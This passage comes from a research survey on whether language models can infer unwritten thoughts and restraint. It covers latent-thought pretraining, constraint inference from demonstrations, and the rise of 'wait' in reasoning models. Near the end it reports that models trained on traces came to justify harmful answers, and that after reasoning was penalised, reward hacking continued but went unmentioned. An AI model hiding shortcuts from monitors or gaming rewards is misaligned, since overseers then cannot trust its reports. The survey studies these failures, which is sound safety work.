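If these were the only two candidates, the loop would choose the angry thought two times in three. The model proposes busyness 2.5 times as often as anger, but its joint probabilities make busyness only 1.25 times as likely, and the weights correct for this mismatch. With more candidates, the chosen thoughts follow the joint probabilities more closely. Those probabilities also come from the model, though, and nobody asks the person who wrote the email what they were thinking.

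The loop improved TinyLlama's MATH score for three rounds. When Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned each version on practice problems before testing it, the score kept improving for a fourth round. The resulting models also beat models given the same amount of training on the original pages. Performance rose steadily as the number of candidates increased from one to eight.

GSM8K scores without fine-tuning fell with each round, although they stayed above those of models trained on ordinary pages. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text had weakened the model's grasp of everyday language. They also warn that a model trained on its own output may amplify its biases. For example, if a model initially attributes most postponed replies to busy schedules, the next version could learn to do the same from those guesses.

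### Thoughts that help predict the next words

A year earlier, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, had trained a model to write a short hidden thought after every token of a document. They took Mistral 7B, a pretrained model with seven billion weights, and trained it further on mathematical web pages. At each position, the model wrote several thoughts and made a prediction after each one. A small added network set how much each thought changed the prediction the model would have made without it.

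Training then strengthened the thoughts that made the author's actual next words more probable. The reward for a thought was

$$r = \log p_{\text{thought}} - \log \bar{p}$$

where $p_{\text{thought}}$ is the probability of those words after that thought, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over the thoughts tried at that position. If one thought gives the words a probability of 0.2 and the average is 0.1, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69.

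Without training on either test, the model's score rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday matters. Training on general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%. The thoughts made little difference in predicting most tokens but helped with some difficult ones, such as the name of a theorem.

A thought can earn the reward without resembling the author's. On one page, a sentence about a proof began "The first of these tends to" and continued "trickiest for students". The model's helpful thought was "in some sense - to be the more difficult", which is a rough draft of the author's next words but doesn't explain why the author wanted to say them.

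Zelikman and colleagues note that, in principle, such thoughts would not help a language model that already predicts text perfectly. A perfect model would already account for every possible thought when calculating the probability of the next word. Real models benefit because writing out intermediate steps breaks a hard calculation into easier ones. Better test scores therefore show that the thoughts help the model, but they are weaker evidence that the thoughts match what the author was thinking.

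A successor, *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), uses reinforcement learning in its final stage to return the model to ordinary next-token prediction, without thought tokens. This saves the time needed to generate them, but leaves no written thoughts to inspect.

### More data and more general text

Later work applied the idea to more text and larger models. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had an existing model write one long commentary on each document, which they appended to the text. They trained two eight-billion-weight models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one with commentaries and one without. The model with commentaries scored 21.8% on MATH and 50.1% on GSM8K, compared with 9.1% and 19.2% for the other, although it was trained on only about a third as many documents. Wang and colleagues estimate that the method makes pretraining data three times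 as efficient.

The prompt for the commentaries asks for the thoughts of an expert analysing the text, not those of its author, and tells the model to skip trivial details. The writer of a recipe might have left out the chilli because her sister hates it, but an expert reader would be more likely to explain what the baking powder does. Commentaries tended to be longer for mathematics and physics. Documents that called for advanced reasoning got about 50% more commentary than those that called for none, so an email in which someone tactfully changes the subject might get very little.

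Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested the approach on general web pages. They wanted to train a model with 300 million weights to predict unseen web pages as well as possible. They had 200 million tokens of real text and used a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to expand it. In one version, they cut each page into pieces and inserted a rationale at every cut, explaining how the next piece followed from what came before. This stretched each page into a very long document, or megadoc.

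With 32 rationales per page, the model predicted unseen pages as well as a model trained on 1.80 times as much real text would be expected to. This is fairly good evidence that inferred thoughts can help with ordinary writing as well as mathematics. But most of the benefit didn't depend on inferred thoughts. Adding 32 separate paraphrases of each page was equivalent to training on 1.48 times as much real text, and joining those paraphrases into one long document raised this to 1.64 times.

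Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, moved the method to mid-training. They had a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, insert thoughts into web pages wherever the text seemed to skip a step, and trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the result. They then gave the Llama model the beginning of a passage and had it write a thought and a continuation. GPT-OSS-120B compared the continuation with the original text and gave it one point if the two were close enough and zero otherwise.

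After a final round of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, this model averaged 38% on five reasoning tests, compared with 12% for the same model without mid-training and 16% for one mid-trained on ordinary text. Training on the inserted thoughts alone didn't always help. When Tan and colleagues used them to train Qwen3-8B, which was already good at mathematics, its GSM8K score fell from 91% to 64%. Reinforcement learning on passages then brought it back to 89%. Training a model to copy another model's thoughts can evidently displace better habits it already has.

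### Whether the thoughts made models more careful

All of these results concern skill at predicting text or solving mathematics, science and other reasoning problems. They don't show whether a model trained on inferred thoughts is more likely to stop, ask a question or admit that it doesn't know. A thought such as "this depends on the patient's weight" could prompt the model to ask for the weight, but the training could equally make it better at constructing reasons to go ahead. Zelikman and colleagues warn that their method has no safeguard against harmful or biased reasoning that helps with prediction.

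Tan and colleagues measure safety and abstention in a separate part of their work that does not try to infer what a human author thought. After answering, the model writes a short assessment of its own answer, which they call post-thinking. The training signal comes from another model's verdict on the answer or from a check of whether it was correct.

In the safety experiment, a small model continued passages of text, some of them toxic, and GPT-OSS-120B judged whether the continuations were safe. An earlier method had produced safe continuations 91.1% of the time. Post-thinking raised this to 94.6%, and to 98.2% when the model wrote eight continuations and used its own assessments to choose one. A failed variant from an earlier experiment scored 99.5% on the same tests by writing meaningless strings of words, so a high score does not guarantee coherent text.

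The abstention experiment had Qwen3-4B solve a problem and then state its confidence in the solution. The researchers counted the model as abstaining whenever its confidence was below 50%. Across five tests, an average of 82.8% of the remaining solutions were correct, compared with 78.6% for a model trained only to solve the problems. The model got better at knowing when to hold back, but it learned this from graded answers, so the result is not evidence that the same caution can be recovered from old text.

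### What a published text can't reveal

A latent thought is an explanation of an existing text. Suppose 100 people receive a rude message. Thirty send an angry reply, 50 send a calm one, and 20 decide not to answer. Of the calm replies, 25 began as angry drafts. A model that guessed perfectly could recover the second thoughts behind those 25 replies, which would be useful. But it would have no text to explain from the 20 people who didn't answer. If it learned only from the 80 replies and the thoughts behind them, it would learn that everyone answers rude messages.

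A later text sometimes helps, as when one of the 20 tells a friend about the message and explains why she ignored it. But then she has written down most of what the model would have had to infer.

Even for the published replies, a plausible reason may be the wrong one. The shoppers who explained their choice of stockings gave sensible reasons and never mentioned position. A model that guesses why someone wrote a calm reply has less information than the shoppers had about their own choices. It will probably favour reasons that people like to put in writing. "I wanted to be fair to him" may come up more often than "I was tired and wanted to go home", regardless of how often each was the real reason.

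Researchers could test whether a model infers unstated thoughts correctly by giving it only the finished answers from think-aloud recordings and comparing its guesses with what people had said. Prediction scores can't replace such a test, because both thoughts about the Monday email make the reply reasonably likely. A model could predict the reply well while attributing it to the wrong thought.

The trained model faces a further difficulty when it writes something new, because it must then produce the thought before the text, using only the context it has been given. Like the factory clone, which in effect acted on a made-up reason, it can't supply a fact that the context doesn't contain. Writing the thought down may have one advantage over the clone's silent guess. A model that writes "the operator would have looked at the warning lamp" has at least identified the missing fact, and although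 the thought alone doesn't make the model ask about the lamp, further training could teach it to.

### Inferring a rule from routes nobody took

If people keep taking a long way round when a short cut is available, something is probably wrong with the short cut. Robotics researchers Scobee and Sastry (2019) turned this intuition into a calculation in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning usually means inferring someone's goal from their behaviour. Scobee and Sastry assume that the goal is known, and infer which states or actions the person must avoid.

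Imagine people crossing a tiled floor. Each possible route $\xi$ has a reward $R(\xi)$, which is higher for shorter routes. People mostly choose good routes but not always the best one, so the probability of a route is proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$. If $C$ is a set of forbidden tiles, the probability of seeing a set of demonstrated routes $D$ is

$$P(D \mid C) = \prod_{\xi \in D} \frac{e^{R(\xi)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)}{S(C)}$$

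Here $\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$ is 1 if the route avoids every forbidden tile and 0 otherwise. $S(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R(\xi)}$ over all allowed routes.

If $C$ forbids a tile that somebody crossed, the whole product is zero. Otherwise the top of each fraction stays the same whatever $C$ is, so the best explanation is the one that makes $S(C)$ as small as possible. In other words, the method looks for the set of tiles that rules out the largest share of the routes people would have been expected to take, without ruling out any that they took:

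$$C^* = \arg\max_C P_0(\text{routes that } C \text{ rules out})$$

where $P_0$ is the probability of a route when no tile is forbidden.

Suppose 30% of otherwise sensible routes cross a certain tile, but none of 50 demonstrations does. If people were free to cross it, the probability that all 50 would avoid it is $0.7^{50}$, or about 2 in 100 million. The demonstrations are roughly 56 million times as probable if the tile is forbidden, so a rule explains them much better than chance does.

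Now suppose that only 1% of sensible routes cross a tile in a far corner. The probability that 50 people would all miss it by chance is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. The tile might be forbidden, but the demonstrations provide almost no evidence of that. In a simulation with 100 demonstrations, Scobee and Sastry's method found several of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because that move would have led away from the goal anyway.

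### Limits on what absence can prove

Without some restriction, the method would infer that everything people happened not to do was forbidden. For example, it would conclude from 50 emails that never mention aubergines that the office had banned the word. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time, always the one that rules out the most behaviour that would otherwise be expected. They stop when another constraint would improve the match with the demonstrations by less than a chosen threshold. A lower threshold finds more of the real constraints but also more false ones.

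One test of the method used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. Recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle were used first to learn what the walkers were aiming for. The method then correctly inferred that something was in the middle of the floor, although it also marked three places that the obstacle didn't cover. This is encouraging for a small test, but it depended on a record of what people did before the obstacle was there. For rules of conduct, a record of how people behaved before the rule is rarely available.

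The results depend heavily on the expected behaviour. If the true share of sensible routes across the first tile were 3% instead of 30%, the chance of seeing none in 50 would be about 22%, and there would be little evidence for a rule. The example's tiny probability of a coincidence is correct only if the 30% figure is right, and somebody may have misjudged which way people wanted to go.

Every demonstration must also obey the constraint. If one person steps on the tile, perhaps by mistake, the method can no longer infer that the tile is forbidden. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes later methods that use soft constraints, which permit occasional violations as long as the average amount of violation stays below a limit. These would suit human conduct better, since most rules of good behaviour have been broken by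 somebody.

Later methods also handle situations too complicated for a list of tiles. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's calculation but trains a neural network to estimate whether each action is allowed in each situation. In general, an imitator looks for the best route to the goal, and the learner compares that route with the expert's. If the imitator goes somewhere the expert never does, the learner treats that place as probably forbidden, and the imitator tries again.

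Liu and colleagues point out that the problem usually has more than one solution, because different sets of constraints can explain the same behaviour equally well. Most methods favour the smallest set. They also assume the rewards are known, because a learner that had to infer both rewards and constraints could often explain a detour either as following a rule or as liking the longer route.

Even when the data shows that people avoid a place, it may not show how firmly they avoid it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a short route is worth 10 points and a longer one is worth 9, but an expert always takes the longer one. This could be explained by a ban on the short route or by a 1.5-point penalty for using it, which would reduce its value to 8.5. If the longer route later becomes slower and its value drops to 8, a learner that inferred a ban still takes it, while one that inferred a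 penalty switches to the short route.

This difference would matter a lot for an AI agent. Suppose it has learned from recordings of engineers who wait for a slow backup before every update. It could infer that they never skip the backup, or that they skip it when the delay matters enough. Both explanations fit the recordings until somebody is in a real hurry, and a cautious developer would want to know which is right before then.

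### An unbroken vase

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues infer what people care about from a single snapshot of their surroundings, with no demonstrations. Their main example is a vase in the middle of a room where someone has been walking about. Walking straight through would have been quicker, so an intact vase suggests that the person chose to go round it. A robot told only to reach the far door can infer that it should go round the vase too.

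For each set of preferences, their method adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have left the room as the robot finds it. Preferences that make the present state more probable become more credible. For instance, if someone who didn't care about the vase had a 10% chance of breaking it each day, it would survive 30 days only about 4% of the time. It would survive one day 90% of the time, so an intact vase after one day would be only weak evidence that the person cared about it.

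The approach is attractive for the problem of unwritten restraint because it uses traces that nobody meant to leave. The person who walked round the vase didn't have to write anything down, but the robot needs to know how the room works, roughly how long the person has been there and what they were trying to do. Shah and colleagues also tested a room in which the vase was far from the person's path but directly in the robot's. The method learned nothing about the vase in that room, since a person who never went near it would have left it standing whether they valued it or not. An AI system that can do things people can't will often be in the same position, with short cuts available that nobody before it had any reason to avoid.

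### Why text seldom supplies the alternatives

Applying these methods to text would require knowing what a writer wanted, what else they could have written, and how likely they would have been to write it if nothing had held them back. Someone crossing a tiled floor has an obvious goal and a limited number of tiles to step on, but someone answering an email could write almost anything, and might want to settle an argument, look competent or get home on time.

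A manager might answer 50 late reports without threatening to sack anybody. If managers with no objection to threats would make one in response to 30% of late reports, her record is strong evidence of restraint. If the rate is 1%, it is weak evidence. Her emails don't contain this rate, and other managers' emails may not help to estimate it, because those managers may also have been holding back.

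A language model could estimate what a typical writer would say next, and researchers could look for places where a particular group departs from that estimate. This might reveal that nurses avoid a phrase other people use. But it would miss any restraint that nearly all writers share, because the model's estimates come from their text. If almost nobody writes a certain cruel remark, the model gives it a low probability, so its absence from a particular letter would not stand out to researchers.

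The absence of an act from a record is evidence of restraint only if the act would have stayed in the record. In the floor experiment, a camera would have recorded anyone who crossed the obstacle. But text can be removed after it is written. An online forum may contain no insults because the members are polite, because moderators delete the insults, or because a developer's filter removed the pages that contained them.

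Some written records suit these methods better. In chess, the goal and the legal moves are both known. Programming is less clearly defined, but a programming language has a fixed set of commands, and automated tests show what a program is supposed to do. If a company's programmers solved thousands of tasks where one risky command would have been the shortest solution, and none used it, they were probably following a rule. A forum that introduces a new policy on a known date is also useful, because researchers can compare what members wrote before and after.

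A rule inferred from such records would still come without its reason. The programmers might avoid the command because it can destroy data, or because an automatic style checker rejects it. A model that learned only to avoid the command would have no basis for determining whether the rule applies to a throwaway script or to a new, equally dangerous command.

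## Reasoning traces, step-by-step supervision and the origin of models' second thoughts

Even if people rarely write down their second thoughts, a model might develop some by trial and error. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour that nobody has demonstrated, as long as the model sometimes tries it and scores better when it does. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published what looked like an example of this.

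### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero using zero-RL, which is reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model. DeepSeek prompted the model to write out its reasoning before answering, but didn't specify how to reason. On mathematics problems, a program gave one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, with a further reward for using the right format.

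The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and training compared them with one another. If attempt $i$ earned the reward $r_i$, its advantage was

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. Ignoring the format reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes all the text in the correct attempts more likely and all the text in the wrong ones less likely. If remarks such as "that can't be right" are more common in correct attempts, the model will start to make them more often, although nobody asked for them. If all 16 attempts fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

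During training, R1-Zero's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. At one point, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. Partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, one version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the beginning.

DeepSeek had skipped fine-tuning partly because people often don't write down their deliberation. According to the paper, the human-written answers that developers use for fine-tuning "often omit critical reasoning components such as explicit reflection and verification steps". On this account, the model learned those steps through reinforcement learning.

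The released model, R1, has a chatty tone because DeepSeek trained it on reasoning rewritten in a conversational style. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek had people rewrite some of it and a language model rewrite more in the same way. R1 more often writes "I", while R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. DeepSeek warns that this vivid style mostly reflects its own engineering and could lead users to trust the model too much.

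### Reconsidering before reinforcement learning

R1-Zero's starting model might already have been able to reconsider. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites work by Liu and colleagues that found self-reflection in models at "epoch 0", before reinforcement learning. It also describes a model that, in an attempt to repeat DeepSeek's experiment, corrected itself in complex ways without human-sounding exclamations. Similarly, Gandhi and colleagues found that Qwen backtracked more than Llama before either had any reinforcement learning.

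Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested whether models can already recover from mistaken reasoning during pretraining. It used 40 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved as training proceeds, from the OLMo-2 family. The researchers gave each checkpoint questions followed by reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and checked whether it could still reach the right one. In one version of the test, other models had planted small errors in correct reasoning, and in the other, the tested models had made the mistakes themselves.

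Testing the checkpoints on six sets of questions gave 240 pairings of a checkpoint and a question set. The models recovered from planted errors at least once in 231 pairings, and from their own errors at least once in 154. They recovered more often as pretraining went on.

"At least once" is a low bar, because the sets with planted errors contained 605 to 9,070 questions. The sets of models' own errors were much smaller, some with fewer than 100 questions, and included only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong. The difference between 231 and 154 therefore doesn't measure how much harder it is for a model to notice its own mistakes. The researchers also treated every correct answer as evidence of reflection, whether or not the model mentioned an error, so a model that ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem afresh would have counted.

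The biggest reservation is that the prompt ended the faulty reasoning with the word "Wait,", so the researchers chose when the model should reconsider. In one example, a half-trained model repeated a wrong answer to a programming question. After the researchers added "Wait,", it continued "I think I got it wrong" and solved the problem. This is good evidence that pretraining can teach a model how to correct a mistake, but it doesn't show that the model learned when to look for one, which is a large part of having a second thought.

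*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a pretrained model reconsidered without such a hint. A small Qwen2.5 model did so in about 0.6% of its answers to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, while a version fine-tuned on R1's traces did so in nearly all of them. When the pretrained model continued the fine-tuned model's reasoning from just before a "wait", it reconsidered in 18.6% of cases.

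They interpret this as a latent ability that the pretrained model seldom uses. The lead-in may also have encouraged reconsidering by sounding like a person thinking aloud, but other evidence supports their view. The pretrained model's internal activity differed between places where it was about to reconsider and similar places where it wasn't. Artificially strengthening that difference improved accuracy by up to 12% on some tests, and weakening it shortened responses by over 32% without much loss of accuracy.

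### Where "wait" came from

If pretrained models can reconsider but seldom do, either reinforcement learning or new training text might make them do it more often. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tried to separate these explanations by tracing the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They had 120 models and checkpoints answer mathematics problems and counted how often the word appeared. They classed a model as using "wait" if it wrote the word at least once per 20,000 tokens on average.

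| Training | Models | Models that used "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL, starting without the word | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, starting without the word | 14 | 13 | 3.54 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting with the word | 9 | 9 | 4.23 |

Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points in the 18 zero-RL runs, but "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of them. Open-Reasoner-Zero went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Part of its accuracy gain probably came from learning the required format, since the starting model scored unusually badly with the prompt. Other phrases for reconsidering, such as "hmm" and "hold on", didn't replace "wait".

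The exception was a run that started from a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. Afterward, it did so 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in real corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The same training didn't have this effect on a larger Qwen3 model. Kou and colleagues suspect that the smaller model picked up the habit in pretraining, which included a lot of material on reasoning, but they couldn't tell whether that material contained reasoning traces.

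Fine-tuning on traces had a much more consistent effect. Only one of the fine-tuned models seldom wrote "wait". It opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, so it may have copied that way of expressing doubt from its training examples.

The Olmo 3 models provide the clearest history because the Allen Institute publishes every stage. The seven-billion-weight model wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training. Zero-RL later raised the rate to about 12.7. The hundredfold increase came during mid-training, for which the developers had added reasoning traces, including some that OpenAI's models had written specifically to demonstrate backtracking. Olmo 3 therefore seems to have learned to write "wait" largely from other models' writing.

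The effect of fine-tuning makes it likely that the traces caused the increase. The timing doesn't prove it, because the mid-training data differed from the pretraining data in many ways.

The effect of reinforcement learning on an inherited "wait" depends on the details. The Allen Institute's method multiplied the word's use in an Olmo model, but Kou and colleagues' method didn't when applied to the same model. They also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait", until it wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word didn't appear once in three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. A test with a much higher length limit showed that the word hadn't disappeared only because responses got shorter. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't preserve the language of doubt for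 its own sake, so "wait" could disappear if it wasn't helping this model find answers.

All of these models had 32 billion weights or fewer, and all the training used English mathematics problems. R1-Zero was far larger, so the results don't settle what happened during its training. They do show that more frequent use of "wait" during reinforcement learning is poor evidence of a new ability unless the developers report how often the model used the word beforehand.

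### Separating the word from the act

Saying "wait" is not a reliable sign of reconsidering. A person can say it while looking for their keys, and can also change their mind silently. The same is true of models. After reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 wrote "wait" 36 times in one solution, including "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

To find out whether the word still meant anything, Kou and colleagues gave models the beginning of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error. They then checked whether the model wrote "wait", or a similar phrase, within its next two sentences. The hit rate is how often it did so after an error, and the false-alarm rate is how often it did so when nothing was wrong. For the word "wait" alone, Olmo 3's rates changed like this during zero-RL:

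| | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

Psychologists summarise such results with a measure of sensitivity,

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A value of 0 means that the word is no more likely after an error than after correct steps. Here $d'$ rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so the word became a better signal of error even though the model also used it more freely.

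In practice, a "wait" was still a weak sign of an error. Suppose one solution in ten contains an error at the point where the model takes over. Before reinforcement learning, about 21% of the model's "waits" would follow an error, and afterwards about 24%, so most of the apparent doubts would concern correct steps.

The researchers also had a panel of ten people with PhD-level training judge whether individual sentences revised an earlier step. By their judgement, revisions rose from 1.3% of sentences before reinforcement learning to 15.9% afterwards. This suggests that reinforcement learning did make Olmo 3 reconsider more often, although the model had already learned the word in mid-training. The exact figures are uncertain because they are based on only 60 sentences.

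A language model's judgments of the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. A different model's judgments matched the panel's on the direction of the change. Gandhi and colleagues also used a language model to count backtracking in mathematical web pages, and a similar check would be useful there.

The models that gained 42.9 points without "wait" may have reconsidered silently, or they may have become better at getting answers right the first time. Kou and colleagues measured the wording, so their results can't tell us which. Silent reconsideration is at least possible, since Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen stopped commenting on its failed attempts but kept trying new ones.

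### Copying second thoughts

A model trained to imitate reasoning traces copies everything in them, including the mistakes that made second thoughts necessary. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, using tiny models trained from scratch on Countdown. One model learned from the full record of a search program that followed each line of calculation until it hit a dead end and then backed up, while the other saw only the correct solutions.

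On new puzzles, the model trained on full records made the most mistakes where the search program had made the most. The model trained on solutions usually found the answer in fewer than ten independent attempts, and solved more puzzles than the other model with the same amount of computing. This comparison assumes a way to check each attempt. Checking is easy in Countdown but not when someone is deciding whether to send an email. On Sudoku, the model that backtracked did better.

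Qin and colleagues found that writing out every step also discouraged the model from doing part of the work silently. When they removed one step from each training record, the model improved enough to roughly match the one trained on solutions. The backtracking that the original model copied from the search program was a poor strategy in itself but a useful starting point for reinforcement learning, which helped the model discover strategies the program had never used.

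Training on traces sometimes leaves a model with fewer second thoughts. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, began with a seven-billion-parameter model that had already learned from R1's traces. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on physics problems and fine-tuned another on correct solutions by a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They counted corrective phrases such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake" in 8,000 traces from each version. The table shows the average number per trace.

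| | All attempts | Correct attempts | Incorrect attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.2 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 23.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 |
| After fine-tuning on traces | 14.4 | 10.4 | 19.9 |

Fine-tuning cut backtracking by 40%, even though the traces became longer. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning overrode the model's own habits more than reinforcement learning did. The new teacher may also have signalled corrections in words that the count didn't include.

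Reinforcement learning seems to have moved backtracking towards problems the model could solve. Some of that shift may only reflect a change in which attempts counted as correct. The overall averages imply that the share of correct attempts rose from about 39% to 54%. If the newly successful attempts had kept the 31.4 corrections typical of the starting model's failures, the average for correct attempts would have risen from 12.9 to about 18 without any change in how often the model corrected itself. That would account for most of the actual rise to 20.6.

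The fine-tuned model backtracked less but scored higher on problems like those in training, at 58.4% against 54.1% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. The model trained by reinforcement learning did better on problems adapted from textbooks and lecture notes, at 14.4% against 10.1%. Woodward and colleagues didn't test whether the difference in backtracking caused the differences in scores.

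How much a model gains from traces also depends on what it can already do. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models of several sizes on reasoning traces. After training only on Countdown traces, a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model improved from 77.8% to 91.5% on MATH500 and from 44.1% to 53.0% on graduate-level science questions. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying, checking and backing up. When the researchers trained models on the same mathematical reasoning traces, the smallest, with 1.7 billion weights, mostly learned to write at length and gained little or nothing.

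The same training made models more likely to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues trained models on the same mathematics problems and solutions with and without full traces, and found that caution fell much more with the traces. Before training, models often refused harmful requests in a sentence or two. Afterwards, a model might begin with a warning, justify answering by describing the information as "for educational purposes", and then provide it. Such self-justification appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with traces, 31.0% after training without them, and 6.3% before either kind of training.

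Ren and colleagues suggest that the traces teach persistence. A model that has learned to look for a way round every obstacle may treat its own reluctance as another obstacle. The examples with traces were also much longer, so they may have weakened the model's refusals in other ways. Either way, second thoughts can work against restraint, as when a model thinks "Wait, there may be another way to do this" when it should hold back.

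Models may still learn restraint by copying text, as they usually learn to write "wait". Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of the safety-related behaviour the team examined in Gemini seemed to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning. The team hadn't expected this, and warns that it may not apply to other models or future versions of Gemini.

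### Judging each step

R1-Zero's training used outcome supervision, which judges only the final answer. This can reward bad reasoning. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes would earn full marks, because the answer, 1/4, is correct. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, so it could penalise the crossing out.

Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023 carried out the best-known early studies of process supervision for language models. In both, people read a model's mathematical solutions and marked where the reasoning was right or wrong. The researchers used these marks to train a second model, called a process reward model, to judge individual steps. Developers can use its judgements to choose the best of several solutions or to provide the reward in reinforcement learning.

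Step-by-step supervision covers the reasoning as well as the result, but it doesn't by itself supply the deliberation that people leave unwritten, because people mark only the steps the model writes. If a person would have paused to ask whether the question made sense, but the model writes no such step, there is nothing to mark. The person marking the solution can also identify an error without showing how they would have noticed it themselves.

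Some ways of scoring steps could even discourage visible second thoughts. A simple method is to estimate the probability $p_k$ that each step is correct and multiply the results:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If a solution's score is the product of each step's probability of being correct, a solution with five steps at 95% scores 0.77. A solution in which the model makes an obvious mistake, points it out and corrects it might have six steps at 95% and one at 5%, which gives a score of 0.04. Training on these scores would favour models that never show a mistake, much as readers might favour writers who delete theirs. Developers can avoid this by choosing not to penalise errors that the model later corrects.

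DeepSeek did not use learned reward models to train R1-Zero's reasoning, either to judge steps or to judge outcomes. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that models tend to find ways to exploit reward models during long training runs, and that retraining the reward models is expensive. It also notes that the quality of a whole response is hard to predict from half of it, because a model that reflects may later contradict what it has written.

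Later methods have tried to get feedback on steps with less human marking. Woodward and colleagues mention rStar-Math, which explores many continuations of a solution to find reasoning paths it can verify. But they attribute most progress in mathematical reasoning so far to training that checks outcomes.

Neither kind of supervision necessarily teaches a model when to stop. Suppose that 2 of 16 attempts at a question are correct, 13 are wrong, and in one the model says "I can't work this out". Under outcome supervision, the admission scores 0, like the wrong answers, so all 14 attempts have an advantage of −0.38 and training makes the admission less likely in future. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than the admission scores.

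Process supervision could reward the admission, but only if whoever marks the steps counts it as a good step. The choice of problems also matters. DeepSeek's mathematics problems all had a reference answer, so "this can't be answered" was never correct. A person who has only done textbook exercises might similarly be slow to notice that a real question is missing a number. DeepSeek dealt with harmful requests separately, using a reward model trained on responses labelled safe or unsafe.

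### What traces leave out

A reasoning trace is also a record, with its own recording rate. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which this rate changed after Google's developers mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of earning a good score without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work otherwise.

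According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the use of terms connected with such hacks fell by 61% during the run, but signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If both measures cover the same shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46.

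The run was small and wasn't part of any released model. In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before, which makes the penalty the likely cause. A developer who penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, including its second thoughts, may therefore get a tidier trace without changing what the model does.

Models also leave reasoning unwritten even when they aren't penalised for writing it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites work by Neel Nanda showing that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve complex reasoning problems without writing any reasoning. The paper also cites earlier research in which more capable models tended to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. One possible reason is that they leave more of their deliberation unwritten, as people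 do after practising something for years.

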